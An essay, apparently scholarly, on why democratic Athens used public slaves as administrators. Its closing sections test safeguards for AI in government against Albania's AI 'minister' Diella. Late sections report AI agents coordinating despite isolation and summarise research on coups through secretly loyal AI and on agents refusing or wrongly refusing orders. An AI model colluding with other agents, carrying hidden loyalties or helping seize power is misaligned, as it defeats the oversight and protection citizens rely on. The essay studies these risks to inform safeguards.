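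Even if every citizen had refused to test coins, however, the city could still have asked a free foreigner.

### Easy to punish

The city could whip its slaves, and they could not resign. Green thinks this is why there is so little evidence of dishonesty among public slaves. In his view, the city offered them a bargain in which they lived very well by the standards of slaves but could expect a whipping and the loss of their position if they cheated.

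This explanation fits the coin tester. His supervisors could not judge silver as well as he could, but they could see whether he was at his table and, if he was not, have him whipped without going to court. Officials who would leave within the year had good reason to prefer subordinates they could punish quickly.

Whipping deters only detectable offences, and a magistrate could not easily tell whether the archive slave had searched for a missing decree. The threat of a whipping also did not stop Phocion's executioner from holding out for his twelve drachmas.

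The lack of recorded dishonesty is also weaker evidence than Green suggests. Most of our information about corrupt citizens comes from speeches at their trials. A magistrate who had a slave whipped left no such speech, so Athens could have had many dishonest clerks we know nothing about. Green also claims that the city banned anything that might produce a dynasty of slave administrators and gave the slaves no prospect of freedom. There is no evidence for either policy, and some against both. The two men called Demetrios who listed offerings for Asklepios were probably father and son, and Pittalakos had probably gained his freedom.

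Green more usefully suggests that rival groups of politicians in Athens expected each other to cheat, and so wanted administrators who belonged to neither side. This would explain why a public slave kept a check on the taxes Androtion collected. It also doesn't need a theory about expertise, because the slave only had to count honestly.

### Ismard's argument about expertise

Ismard accepts that Athens needed permanent staff because its offices changed hands every year. His explanation for why it chose slaves starts from the democratic principle that all citizens should share in office. Under the aristocracy, families had justified their hold on power partly by their long experience of it. A democracy could not accept this argument, since it would have entitled a few experienced men to govern everyone else.

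Some tasks still required experience. If a small class of citizens had performed them, its members might have used their knowledge to claim authority. A slave could not do this, however much he knew, because he could not speak in the Assembly or hold office. Giving the work to slaves let the Athenians use expert knowledge while keeping it out of politics, a result Ismard calls "neutralized politics". The slaves' work affected citizens' money and rights, but nobody competed for their posts as politicians competed for influence.

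Slaves' lack of political rights cannot fully explain the choice, because free foreigners had none either. Ismard adds that the low status of slaves dishonoured the posts they held. A respected foreign banker might have made coin testing look like a position of authority, and the Assembly might even have rewarded him with citizenship. A slave whom the conveners could whip was unlikely to make the post look that way. Yet the city also gave some of its slaves honours and reserved seats in the theatre, which is hard to reconcile with Ismard's explanation.

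Demont objects that very few slaves are known to have been experts, and mentions only the coin testers and a sanctuary clerk. This is too strict, because the archive slaves and men like Eukles also had skills that most magistrates lacked. But even a generous count would give a few dozen skilled slaves over two centuries, while the archers numbered three hundred from the start. Ismard's argument about expertise therefore concerns a small and unusual part of the workforce. Ismard also has to account for citizens such as Pericles and Nikomachos, whose knowledge helped them win office.

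Green makes a different objection, that Ismard credits the founders of the democracy with more abstract thinking than they were capable of. Green imagines practical politicians adapting old customs as they went along. He is probably right about how the practice began, but people may keep an arrangement for an advantage that nobody planned. If the Athenians valued slaves for keeping expertise and political standing apart, we would expect them to have been uneasy when a free man had both. The hostility to Nikomachos and the rule against repeated service as an under-secretary are signs of such unease. They give some support to Ismard's argument as an explanation of why the practice lasted, but not of why the city bought its first slaves.

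### Plato's clerks and the gifts of Zeus

Ismard finds a version of the same idea in Plato's *Statesman*. A visitor from Elea, a Greek city in southern Italy, and a young man called Socrates (not the philosopher) are trying to define the statesman by eliminating everyone who merely resembles him. The visitor predicts that they will find the statesman's rivals among slaves and servants. At 290a to c, they come to men who have become skilled clerks "by long practice" and others who are clever at various services for public officials. The young man immediately answers that these men are servants and do not rule. The visitor agrees that it would be absurd to look for the statesman in a servile position.

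Plato could evidently imagine that experienced administrators might claim to govern. He dismissed their claim because of their position, without arguing that they lacked knowledge. Ismard thinks the Athenians did much the same in practice, and he regards Plato's distinction between ruling and serving as a commonplace that reflected how Greek cities worked.

But Plato does not say that the clerks were slaves. Shortly before this passage, the visitor sets aside bought slaves because they have the least claim to the art of ruling. He then turns to free men who choose to serve others, such as merchants and money-changers, and comes to the clerks after them, so Plato may have been thinking of free under-secretaries. The passage is good evidence of his contempt for service, but it cannot show who did the clerical work in Athens.

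The myth in Plato's *Protagoras* concerns citizens. Socrates observes that the Athenians take advice about ships only from shipbuilders but let anyone advise them on governing the city. Protagoras, who teaches political skill for a fee, replies that Prometheus gave human beings fire and technical skills, but they wronged one another whenever they tried to live together, so Zeus sent Hermes to bring them justice and respect for others. Hermes asked whether to give these to only a few people, like the technical skills, since one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, because cities could not exist if only a few had them.

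According to Hunt, Ismard thinks that this myth justifies both including ordinary citizens in politics and excluding public slaves, who had only technical knowledge. The myth clearly supports including ordinary citizens, but it does not support excluding slaves, because Zeus makes no exception for them. By the logic of the story, the coin tester had received justice and respect like everyone else, as well as a skill that most citizens lacked, but the Athenians excluded him from politics because he was a slave.

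Demont points out another difficulty. Protagoras, the character who defends the democracy in this dialogue, also believes in political expertise. He argues that although everyone needs some political ability, some people have more of it than others and experts like himself can teach it. The remark about shipbuilders also shows that technical experts could address the Assembly themselves. The citizens took a shipbuilder's advice about ships, but his expertise gave him no special right to decide whether to go to war.

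### Resistance to the state

The other half of Ismard's argument is about the state, and historians disagree about whether the Greek city was one. Mogens Hansen compares it to a modern state, in the sense of a permanent public power above both rulers and ruled. Moshe Berent calls it a stateless community because it had no separate body with a monopoly on force.

Ismard looks for a middle ground between these positions in the work of Pierre Clastres, a French anthropologist who studied peoples of South America, including the Tupi-Guarani. Clastres argued that societies without a state prevented one from forming by stopping any group from becoming independent of the rest. Their chiefs represented the unity of the people and made speeches to them, but had no power to command them.

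In Ismard's view, the Athenians resisted the state by using slaves as administrators. They liked to think that the community governed itself directly, and permanent administrators were an awkward reminder that this was not quite true. By giving these posts to slaves, the city made the administrators politically invisible and ensured that they could not become an authority of their own and obstruct the people's will.

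Clastres might not have welcomed this use of his theory, because he blamed Greek philosophers for the idea that politics always divides people into those who command and those who obey. Ismard answers that this idea fit Plato's philosophy better than it fit real cities. He cites Aristotle, who said that a ruler should learn by being ruled, and that a city where the same people always obey consists of masters and slaves.

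The theory explains the use of slaves as archers better than Ismard's argument about expertise does, since armed citizens with permanent power over other citizens would have looked very much like a separate state. The claim about invisibility is harder to accept. Athenians chose Eukles by a show of hands, carved slaves' names on public monuments and saw the Council's attendants at the front of the theatre. Ismard could reply that people saw these men every day without thinking of them as part of the government. This may be true, but it makes his claim difficult to test, because evidence that the slaves were well known could then never count against it.

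Christophe Pébarthe, a historian of Athenian record-keeping, disputed Ismard's book in a 2015 review, and Demont cites both the review and Ismard's reply. Ismard's article lists Pébarthe's earlier research among the studies showing that Greek cities used writing more bureaucratically than historians had thought. This research casts some doubt on the idea that Athenians wanted to hide their bureaucracy. Citizen secretaries, auditors and treasurers handled documents throughout the year, and the city displayed many of the results on stone.

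Ismard draws a much larger conclusion in his book, which Jones quotes, that slavery was "the price to be paid for direct democracy". The review *« La Cité et ses esclaves », de Paulin Ismard* quotes him as saying, in a later book, that slavery was closely linked to the political self-rule that we call democracy. Athens certainly relied partly on owning people to run its administration, but it does not follow that it had no alternative. The democracy survived the loss of the archers, and citizens took over their work in the Assembly. Free clerks would have cost more and might have caused political trouble, but no evidence shows that the democracy would have failed with them.

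### Slaves as truthful witnesses

Near the end of his book, Ismard suggests that slaves were also useful as witnesses to the truth, because someone outside the community can state a truth that its members cannot see or will not admit. According to Hunt, Ismard relies on three texts. In Sophocles' tragedy *Oedipus the King*, a slave who once worked as a royal shepherd reveals who the king's parents were. In the *Phaedo*, the prison servant recognises Socrates' goodness when the jurors have failed to. In the Acts of the Apostles, a eunuch in the service of the queen of Ethiopia becomes the first non-Jewish convert to Christianity. The philosopher Michel Foucault identified four kinds of truth-teller in the ancient world, and Ismard wants to add the public slave as a fifth.

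Demont finds the inclusion of the eunuch a little strange. The three texts span about five hundred years, and only the prison servant worked for Athens. All three authors also had reasons to make a humble outsider speak the truth, so the scenes are better evidence about storytelling than about why a city bought slaves to work as clerks.

Athenian accounting offers Ismard firmer support, since the city relied on slaves' records when it checked its magistrates. But the secretaries' copies of Eukles' list show that it did not simply trust the slaves to be truthful. Athenian courts normally accepted a slave's evidence only if he had given it under torture. Speakers sometimes praised such evidence as more reliable than that of free witnesses, but they attributed its reliability to the torture.

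### Ober and the knowledge of ordinary citizens

Josiah Ober, a historian at Stanford University, attributes the success of Athens mainly to what its citizens knew. He argues that democratic procedures brought together knowledge scattered among many people, which helped Athens outdo its rivals in trade, war and the arts. The political theorist Hélène Landemore summarises his view in an excerpt from her book that Talking Points Memo published in 2026.

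The Council, whose members came from every part of Attica, is an example of how this could work. If they were discussing how to get timber for new ships, one might know the merchants, another might have rowed in the fleet and a third might know what had gone wrong with the last contract. By talking to each other, they could reach a better decision than any of them would have reached alone, without needing to be experts in naval supply.

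To test coins, the city needed someone who knew how to check the metal beneath the surface. Suppose eleven shoppers examine a doubtful coin and each has a 60 per cent chance of judging it correctly. If their judgments are independent, a majority vote will be right about 75 per cent of the time. But if a good silver coating deceives them all for the same reason, their judgments are not independent, and asking more shoppers will hardly help.

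Ober's account and Ismard's can therefore both be true, but of different tasks. In the same excerpt, Landemore quotes Ober's remark that participants did not need to understand all the "complex workings" of the democratic machine. The slaves in the archive understood some of these workings that citizens did not. Demont notes that Ismard adopts a view like Ober's, in which citizens exchange incomplete knowledge as equals. The two historians differ mainly in emphasis, since Ober credits Athenian success to the knowledge citizens shared, while Ismard stresses the specialised work that made this sharing possible.

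Ismard has since given citizens more credit for administrative skill. In 2024 he and the philosopher Arnaud Macé published *La Cité et le nombre*, on the reforms of Cleisthenes. According to Books and Ideas (2025), they argue that sorting and classifying were skills widely shared by ordinary citizens, and that these skills made it possible to reorganise the whole citizen body. If so, the average Athenian would have understood how to file documents, and the archive slaves' advantage would have been their knowledge of a particular collection after years of working with it. That would support the simple explanation based on rotation more than the idea that the city had to contain a dangerous expertise.

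### Slave administrators who gained power

Kings and tyrants also used slaves as administrators, for reasons that had nothing to do with democracy. Ismard explains that a ruler's relatives were often his most dangerous rivals, while a slave had no family claim to the throne and no rights except those the ruler gave him. This made slaves useful to early Islamic dynasties and to many African kingdoms. But the slaves sometimes formed families and alliances of their own and took control. The anthropologist Claude Meillassoux invented the word "anceocracy" for government by such slaves.

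Hunt mentions two early Greek examples from Ismard's book. The first is Maiandrios, the secretary of Polycrates, tyrant of the island of Samos. Around 522 BC Polycrates left Maiandrios in charge and went to meet a Persian governor, who murdered Polycrates. Herodotus says that Maiandrios offered the Samians equality under the law, but one of them called him low-born and demanded an account of the money he had handled. Maiandrios then invited his leading opponents to the citadel, supposedly to give them his accounts, and imprisoned them. He is a doubtful example of a slave in power, because Herodotus introduces him as one of the townsmen. Lucian called him Polycrates' servant, but he was writing nearly seven hundred years after the events.

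Mikythos is a better example, since Herodotus calls him a household servant of Anaxilas, the tyrant of Rhegium in southern Italy. When Anaxilas died in 476 BC, Mikythos governed the city for the tyrant's young sons. The later historian Diodorus says that the sons eventually asked for his accounts and found them so honest that they begged him to stay in power, but he refused and retired to Greece. Herodotus says only that he was an exile from Rhegium, which suggests a less friendly departure.

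The Mamluks of Egypt took power on a much larger scale. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of young men, many of them from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where Athens had probably found its archers. They lived and trained together as cavalry. They usually received their freedom after training, but remained attached to their master and to each other. The sultan died in 1249, and the next year some of his Mamluks killed his son and heir. Men of the same background then ruled Egypt until 1517.

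Public slaves in Athens differed from the Mamluks in several ways. They had no single master whose favour could make them powerful. They took orders from boards of citizens that changed every year. Ismard finds that most inscriptions show a slave doing his job alone. Hunt reports from Ismard's book that public slaves did not develop a common identity and did not usually fight in wars. Citizens made up much of the army. Demont notes that many slaves served in the navy, but they rowed alongside free men and did not form a separate force.

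The archers are a partial exception, since they were armed, dressed alike and, according to a late source, lived together. But they faced a citizen body of tens of thousands with its own weapons. The Mamluks, by contrast, were the best troops in Egypt, so nobody there could easily stop them.

These comparisons show that slavery alone does not keep administrators from taking power, but they are less helpful for deciding which of the differences protected Athens. Maiandrios and Mikythos gained power without a corps of fellow slaves, so a common identity cannot be necessary. In all three cases, a single ruler had trusted his servants with great power and then died. The Assembly could not die or leave a trusted servant in charge of its heirs. The lack of a single master is therefore the most likely reason no public slave ever ruled Athens.

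This remains a hypothesis. Historians remember Maiandrios, Mikythos and the Mamluks because they gained power, while countless royal slaves who served obediently are forgotten. The cases also differ in size, religion, military technology and date. They support the claim that Athenian institutions made a takeover by slaves very difficult, but they do not show that the Athenians designed those institutions for that purpose, or that they chose slaves because they feared what free experts might do.

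### Landemore's use of Athens

In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), Landemore, who teaches at Yale University, proposes that citizens chosen by lot should take over much of the work of elected politicians. One objection is that ordinary people know too little to make laws about complicated subjects. In the excerpt in Talking Points Memo, she replies that Athens made good use of experts while keeping them subordinate to the citizens' judgment, and that many of these experts were slaves.

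Elsewhere in the book she relies on Ismard for a stronger claim, that slaves were the only experts allowed to give direct support to citizens as lawmakers. The Mises Institute's critical review, *Does Democracy Require Conformity and Equality?*, quotes it. The claim goes too far, because Nikomachos, who prepared the laws, was a citizen, and free shipbuilders could advise the Assembly. Her more general point does not depend on the claim about slaves. She also says that when generals and magistrates had expert knowledge, they used it to serve ends that the citizens had chosen.

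The Mises Institute's reviewer answers Landemore by citing the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who complained that the modern masses no longer defer to people who understand public problems better than they do, and try to turn café opinions into law. The reviewer adds that Athenian intellectuals were in danger if the masses became suspicious of them, and cites the execution of Socrates as proof. He expects Landemore to reply that groups of people with different outlooks can solve problems better than groups of the most able people, and thinks she is naïve to rely on this.

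Socrates' death shows that a large jury of ordinary citizens could punish a man for what he said. This matters for Landemore's proposal, because citizen lawmakers would depend on experts willing to tell them unwelcome things. But Socrates is a poor example of what happened to experts who advised the city, because his accusers charged him with impiety and corrupting the young, and in Plato's account he denied having any special wisdom to teach.

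The way Athens controlled its expert slaves is another difficulty for Landemore, who condemns slavery and wants to keep only the principle that experts should serve citizens. The coin tester was subordinate partly because the city owned him, could have him whipped and denied him any part in politics. A free scientist who advises a citizens' assembly can resign, criticise its decision in public or run for office. The assembly could still choose its advisers, hear from several who disagree and keep the final vote. The Athenians used similar methods with free experts, whose advice the Assembly could always reject. Those free experts are a better precedent for Landemore's proposal than the slaves are.

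## What the comparison with AI in government can show

Like Landemore, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas looks to Athens for a way to use experts without obeying them, and he applies the idea to AI. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, he argues that democracies need experts to inform their decisions, but that experts must be "on tap, not on top". He thinks AI could help ordinary citizens take part in government by explaining a proposal in a way that suits each reader, finding the people a decision would affect most, or drawing a random sample of the population to serve as an advisory council. But he rejects the idea that an AI system could collect everyone's preferences and work out the best policy from them. He thinks democracy requires citizens to form judgments by arguing with each other and to take responsibility for the result.

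Tasioulas developed this view with Josiah Ober, the historian who credits Athenian success to the knowledge of ordinary citizens. Their white paper, *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), recommends treating AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help people to live well. In his *Politics*, Aristotle called the slave a living tool, and claimed that some people were slaves by nature because they could follow reasoning but could not deliberate for themselves. Ober and Tasioulas reject this theory, and see in it the danger of using beings with intellects comparable to ours as mere instruments. They oppose building artificial beings of that kind. The public slaves contradict Aristotle's theory, since the coin tester had to judge silver for himself every day.

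Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, used the language of slavery differently. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, an essay published in 2010, she argued that people own robots and decide what they are for, and so should treat them as property. She worried that people who regarded machines as companions would neglect one another, and that manufacturers would avoid responsibility for what their machines did. By "slave" she meant a servant that somebody owns, and she was not defending human slavery. She has since said that the word was a mistake, because nobody can use it without invoking the history of human slavery. She still thinks that AI systems are products that people and companies must answer for, and she has argued against giving them legal personality.

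Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, cites Bryson's essay in a proposal to give every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agent would read each bill and vote according to its owner's opinions, and the owner could step in at any time. Lavi considers the dangers of manipulation and lost privacy, but thinks the most serious problem is that only powerful leaders could set up the system, and it would take away their power. Lavi replies that people should develop it anyway, because a country might adopt the system once it exists but cannot do so before then.

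Tasioulas' objection to automated democracy applies to this plan too. An agent that votes according to its owner's existing opinions leaves out the argument that might have changed them. The plan would also reverse the Athenian division of work, in which slaves kept the records and citizens voted.

Ober and Tasioulas discuss Aristotle's theory of slavery, and Bryson used slavery as a metaphor. The comparison between AI systems and the public slaves who ran an archive or tested coins is an inference from the Athenian evidence, not a claim these writers make. To test it, we can ask whether a government that gets its AI from a private firm has anything similar to the safeguards that limited public slaves. Albania, whose government calls an AI system a minister, is one case.

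### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer program called Diella would join his government. Diella had worked since January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, and appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama called it a "servant of public procurement" and promised that it would take over decisions on tenders for government contracts from the ministries.

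One of Rama's reasons for appointing an AI minister resembles an explanation for Athens' use of Scythian archers, who had no relatives in the city. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes an interview in which Rama said that Albania was a country of cousins, where completely fair dealing was difficult, while technology had no friends.

Diella's legal status was much more modest than the announcement suggested. A presidential decree of 12 September 2025 gave Rama himself "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", as DW reported, and the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. When the avatar first addressed parliament, Rama gave it part of his own speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

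Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament went to the Constitutional Court to challenge the decree and another that appointed the cabinet. They argued that the president had created a new kind of minister without the authority to do so. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. As 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports, the majority found that Diella had no legal personality, could not act independently and was not a member of the cabinet. They described it as a data-processing tool. In their view, using such a tool cannot create or transfer a public power, and the official who holds the power by law remains responsible for what he does with it.

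The court did not rule on the merits, because it held that the decrees were not general rules of the kind it could review and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers. Two judges wanted to rule on the merits. They thought that a minister had to be a human being who could bear political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

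Diella therefore has no legal powers of its own, although JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reports that the government's website presented it as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. Its work is mostly on e-Albania. 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports on a video message in which the government had the avatar announce that its latest version handled about 20,000 interactions a day and describe procurement reform as a task still ahead. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had reported in September, a year after Rama's promise, that Diella's role in tenders was still in development.

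### Ownership by the whole city

Athens owned its coin tester outright, so the seller could not take him back or change how he worked. Albania does not own its AI system, Diella, in this sense. ABC Color reports that AKSHI, the state agency for information technology, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A government that buys AI this way may own the application, but it usually pays for access to the underlying model, the trained program that produces the answers. The supplier can revise the model, raise its price or stop offering it.

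Even the right to use Diella's face and voice is in dispute. They belong to the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to their use for the assistant on e-Albania but not for a minister. She is demanding a million euros in compensation. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed Bisha's case to continue.

A government could get closer to the Athenian position by running a model on its own computers. Some firms publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. A firm cannot take back or secretly alter a copy that the government already holds. But the government would still depend on how the firm had trained the model, much as the Council had to rely partly on what a slave dealer told it about a man's skills and character.

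State ownership would not be enough either. The public slaves belonged to the whole citizen body and took orders from boards that changed every year, while the Albanian decree makes one man responsible for Diella. According to an opinion article in European Western Balkans (2025), the government has a monopoly on the data and no independent watchdog examines how the system works. If this is right, Diella's position is closer to that of a secretary to a tyrant such as Polycrates of Samos than to that of the slave in the Metroon, although Rama, unlike Polycrates, has to win elections.

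### Tasks fixed by public law

Nikophon's law set out what the coin tester had to do with each kind of coin, and a copy stood at his post. The decree of September 2025 contains no such list of duties for Diella. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, gives the most detailed account of its planned work. In this account, Diella would help describe what the government needs to buy, set the conditions that bidders must meet and the maximum price, and check that their documents are complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official.

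Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court wanted firmer safeguards: a clear and predictable legal basis wherever AI might affect people's rights or duties, human supervision, and the power to suspend a system if someone might have manipulated its data. These requirements apply to the future use of AI, and parliament and the government are responsible for meeting them.

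Governments can reproduce this safeguard more easily than they can reproduce public ownership. A legislature can define an AI system's task in a statute, and the agency that runs the system can publish the instructions it gives to the model. Some AI firms already publish documents describing how their models should behave, but they write these documents themselves and can revise them without any legislature's approval.

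A statute cannot ensure that a model follows it. Nikophon could not ensure that the tester worked honestly either, though he could order him to. But a copy of the law stood beside the tester's table, so customers could judge his work against it. A published rule for Diella would let a company that had lost a tender judge Diella's work in the same way.

### Double records

Computers make it much easier to produce separate copies, like those the secretaries kept of Eukles' list. An AI system can record every document it receives and every recommendation it makes, and the government could immediately send copies to the national auditor and the bidders. McCarthy Tétrault reports that Diella's design includes an audit trail.

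The value of the record depends on who keeps it. Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, over alleged tender-rigging. 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026) summarises an inquiry by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, and notes that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. But if AKSHI kept the only log, a dishonest official there could interfere with a tender and then change the record. The Athenians avoided this problem by giving the copies to men who held different offices.

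Copies also repeat any error in the original, whether the original is a slave's inventory or an AI system's log. The log records what the system recommended, but not whether the recommendation was right. A second AI system could check the first, but if both use the same model, they may make the same mistake.

When a private firm supplies the model, the government faces a difficulty that Athens did not have. An auditor who wants to repeat a decision a year later needs the version of the model used at the time, and the firm may have withdrawn it. The contract could require the firm to keep every version the government has used. Without such a clause, the auditor has a record of the decision but no way to test how the system reached it.

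### Punishment

The whip has no equivalent for an AI system. The tester knew that he would be whipped if he neglected his work, and this could deter him from doing so. Developers train models with numerical rewards and penalties, but these mostly shape a model before it starts work. Engineers can also correct, restrict or switch off a system that has gone wrong, but it is doubtful whether the prospect of this deters a system as the whip deterred a man. In the interview that Ta Nea quotes, Rama said that technology had the advantage of not fearing reprisals. He evidently meant reprisals by criminals, but Diella's supervisors cannot frighten it either.

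The Athenians had a separate procedure for lifeless things that had caused a death. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the King-archon and the heads of the tribes tried them. Aeschines says that the Athenians cast wood, stone or iron out of the country if it had killed someone. This cannot have been meant as a deterrent, but it removed the object and presumably the pollution with it. Withdrawing a faulty AI system has a similar purpose, which is to remove the source of harm.

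A government can still punish the people and companies behind the system. Nikophon's law also set penalties for negligent magistrates, and modern states can easily adopt this part of it. They can also fine the supplier, although a fine scaled to a small country's budget may matter little to one of the world's largest companies.

The Albanian court also left responsibility with the official who holds the legal power. Yet ABC Color reports that no named person is legally responsible for Diella. The decree makes Rama responsible for setting Diella up and running it, but does not identify the official who would have to answer for a particular tender. The court's principle will be hard to apply until a law identifies that official.

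Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French AI researcher and philosopher, fears that responsibility will disappear. In Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, he says that if a machine makes public decisions, "we are reduced to the state of slaves". The court's ruling addresses this fear in law, but not necessarily in practice. An official who receives hundreds of recommendations a week and has never found a wrong one may start approving them unread. He would still be liable for mistakes, but his review would no longer prevent them.

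### Dispersal among posts

Public slaves usually worked alone, at separate posts. If the coin tester in the Agora took bribes, his colleague in Piraeus might still be honest. Offices that use the same AI model lack this protection, because they share the model's faults and a single update can change how all of them work.

Suppose ten ministries each employ a clerk to check bids, and each clerk independently has a one in ten chance of favouring a certain company. On average, one ministry will have a biased clerk, and an auditor can find him by comparing his decisions with those of the others. The chance that all ten are biased is one in ten billion. If the ministries instead use the same AI model, and the model has a one in ten chance of the same bias, the average is still one biased ministry. But there is now a one in ten chance that all ten are biased, in which case comparing their decisions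 would not reveal the bias.

Copies of a model also share their training, as the Mamluks did. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another. A government therefore cannot assume that giving agents separate tasks will keep them from coordinating, and has to check what they can send each other.

Using several suppliers would help if their products did not rely on the same underlying model. Albania's government is concentrating work in one system, Diella, which already serves the public on e-Albania and is supposed to help with procurement. McCarthy Tétrault also describes plans for 83 AI assistants, one for each member of parliament from Rama's party. Rama has presented them as Diella's "children".

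### Citizens able to judge the result

Athenians could only partly check the coin tester's work, because his wrong approvals were much harder to detect than his wrong rejections. AI systems leave citizens in a similar position. Someone who asks Diella for a birth certificate can see whether it has the right name on it. A builder who loses a contract to mend a school roof can check a claim that his insurance had expired. But he would find it hard to prove that the conditions of the tender, which Diella is supposed to help write, had favoured a rival.

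In his article for Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas gives a reason to examine how a system reaches its results as well as the results themselves. He says that Lex Machina, a computer system, can predict the outcome of American patent cases as accurately as a top lawyer. It uses facts such as the names of the judge and the lawyers, or the amount of money at stake. Anyone who saw only its correct predictions might suppose that it was applying patent law. A procurement system could likewise choose good contractors for a while by relying on something irrelevant, such as their address, and then fail when circumstances changed.

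Ober and Tasioulas therefore propose a qualified right to a human decision. It would bar AI from some decisions and, in others, let people opt out or appeal to a human. This goes further than Nikophon's law, which provided no appeal against the tester's finding.

Private suppliers can make checking harder if they treat how their systems work as a trade secret. A government can require disclosure when it buys a system, but most voters would still need help to understand the disclosures, and independent specialists could provide some of it. Just as Athens rewarded successful denouncers, a modern state could pay researchers or losing bidders who proved that a system had made a serious error, though it would first have to give them enough information to find one.

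### Loyalty and dependence

All these safeguards work better against a dishonest or mistaken clerk than against a ruler who controls an obedient staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A person who wants to seize power normally needs many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. If AI systems could do their work, this obstacle would disappear. The systems might be openly loyal to one leader, or someone might have built a secret loyalty into them. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable systems. The paper's recommendations include independent checks for secret loyalties and rules that stop anyone from directing a government's AI systems alone.

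The obedience of prison attendants and citizens under the Thirty suggests that human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, but refusal can matter even when it is uncommon. The Thirty could not rely on the Athenians, so they needed Spartan backing and had to hire guards. A ruler with loyal machines might avoid that expense and the dependence on allies. A sceptic may answer that the ruler's opponents would have machines too. That is reasonable unless one group has much better systems than everybody else, which is why sole access is so important to the argument.

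Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when the person they work for tells them to. In their view, the law could impose duties on an agent without giving it rights. The agent would then have a recognised ground for refusing an unlawful order, which the prison slaves lacked.

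The arrest of Theramenes shows how difficult this might be. An AI agent in the attendants' place would have had to recognise that Critias was misusing the regime's own rules. In Aristotle's version, the execution was legal under those rules, so an agent that obeyed the law in force might have carried it out. The proposal would therefore work better against rulers who break the law than against those who control lawmaking. It would still be useful, because a group trying to take over a working democracy will usually have to break some laws before it can change them.

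Some officials will have the opposite worry, that an agent might wrongly refuse a legal order in an emergency. O'Keefe's proposal could address this by limiting refusal to clear and serious violations and sending doubtful cases to a human lawyer or a court.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how citizens could lose control without a coup. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI systems produced the wealth and did the work, citizens might keep the vote but lose much of their bargaining power. Athens never came close to this, because although magistrates needed the archive slaves to find documents, the city still relied on its citizens to fight, row, judge lawsuits and fill its offices. We can therefore learn little from Athens about a state in which machines do most of these things.

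One reply is that voters could see the change coming, perhaps with the help of AI advisers, and use their votes to tax and regulate the new economy while they still had the power. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and has remained a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the state. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that economic power would bring influence over politics and culture, so people might not use their votes in time. Nobody can settle this disagreement from past cases, because no state has yet been able to do without its citizens' work.

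### A person and a product

Public slaves were people, and Athens wronged them by owning them. The pay and honours some received do not excuse this, nor does the usefulness of their work to the democracy.

People disagree about whether an AI system can be wronged. Ober and Tasioulas argue that existing systems do not share the nature on which human ethics rests, nor will any system likely to be built in the foreseeable future. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should prepare for it. AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, but this does not show that they can feel anything.

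This disagreement affects which safeguards a government may copy. If AI systems are only tools, owning them and switching them off harms nobody. Aristotle imagined such tools in the *Politics*, writing that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. But if some AI systems turn out to have interests, a government would need a justification for owning them that Athens never had for owning Eukles. Published rules, separate copies of records and penalties for negligent magistrates avoid this problem because they do not require the government to own or hurt anyone.
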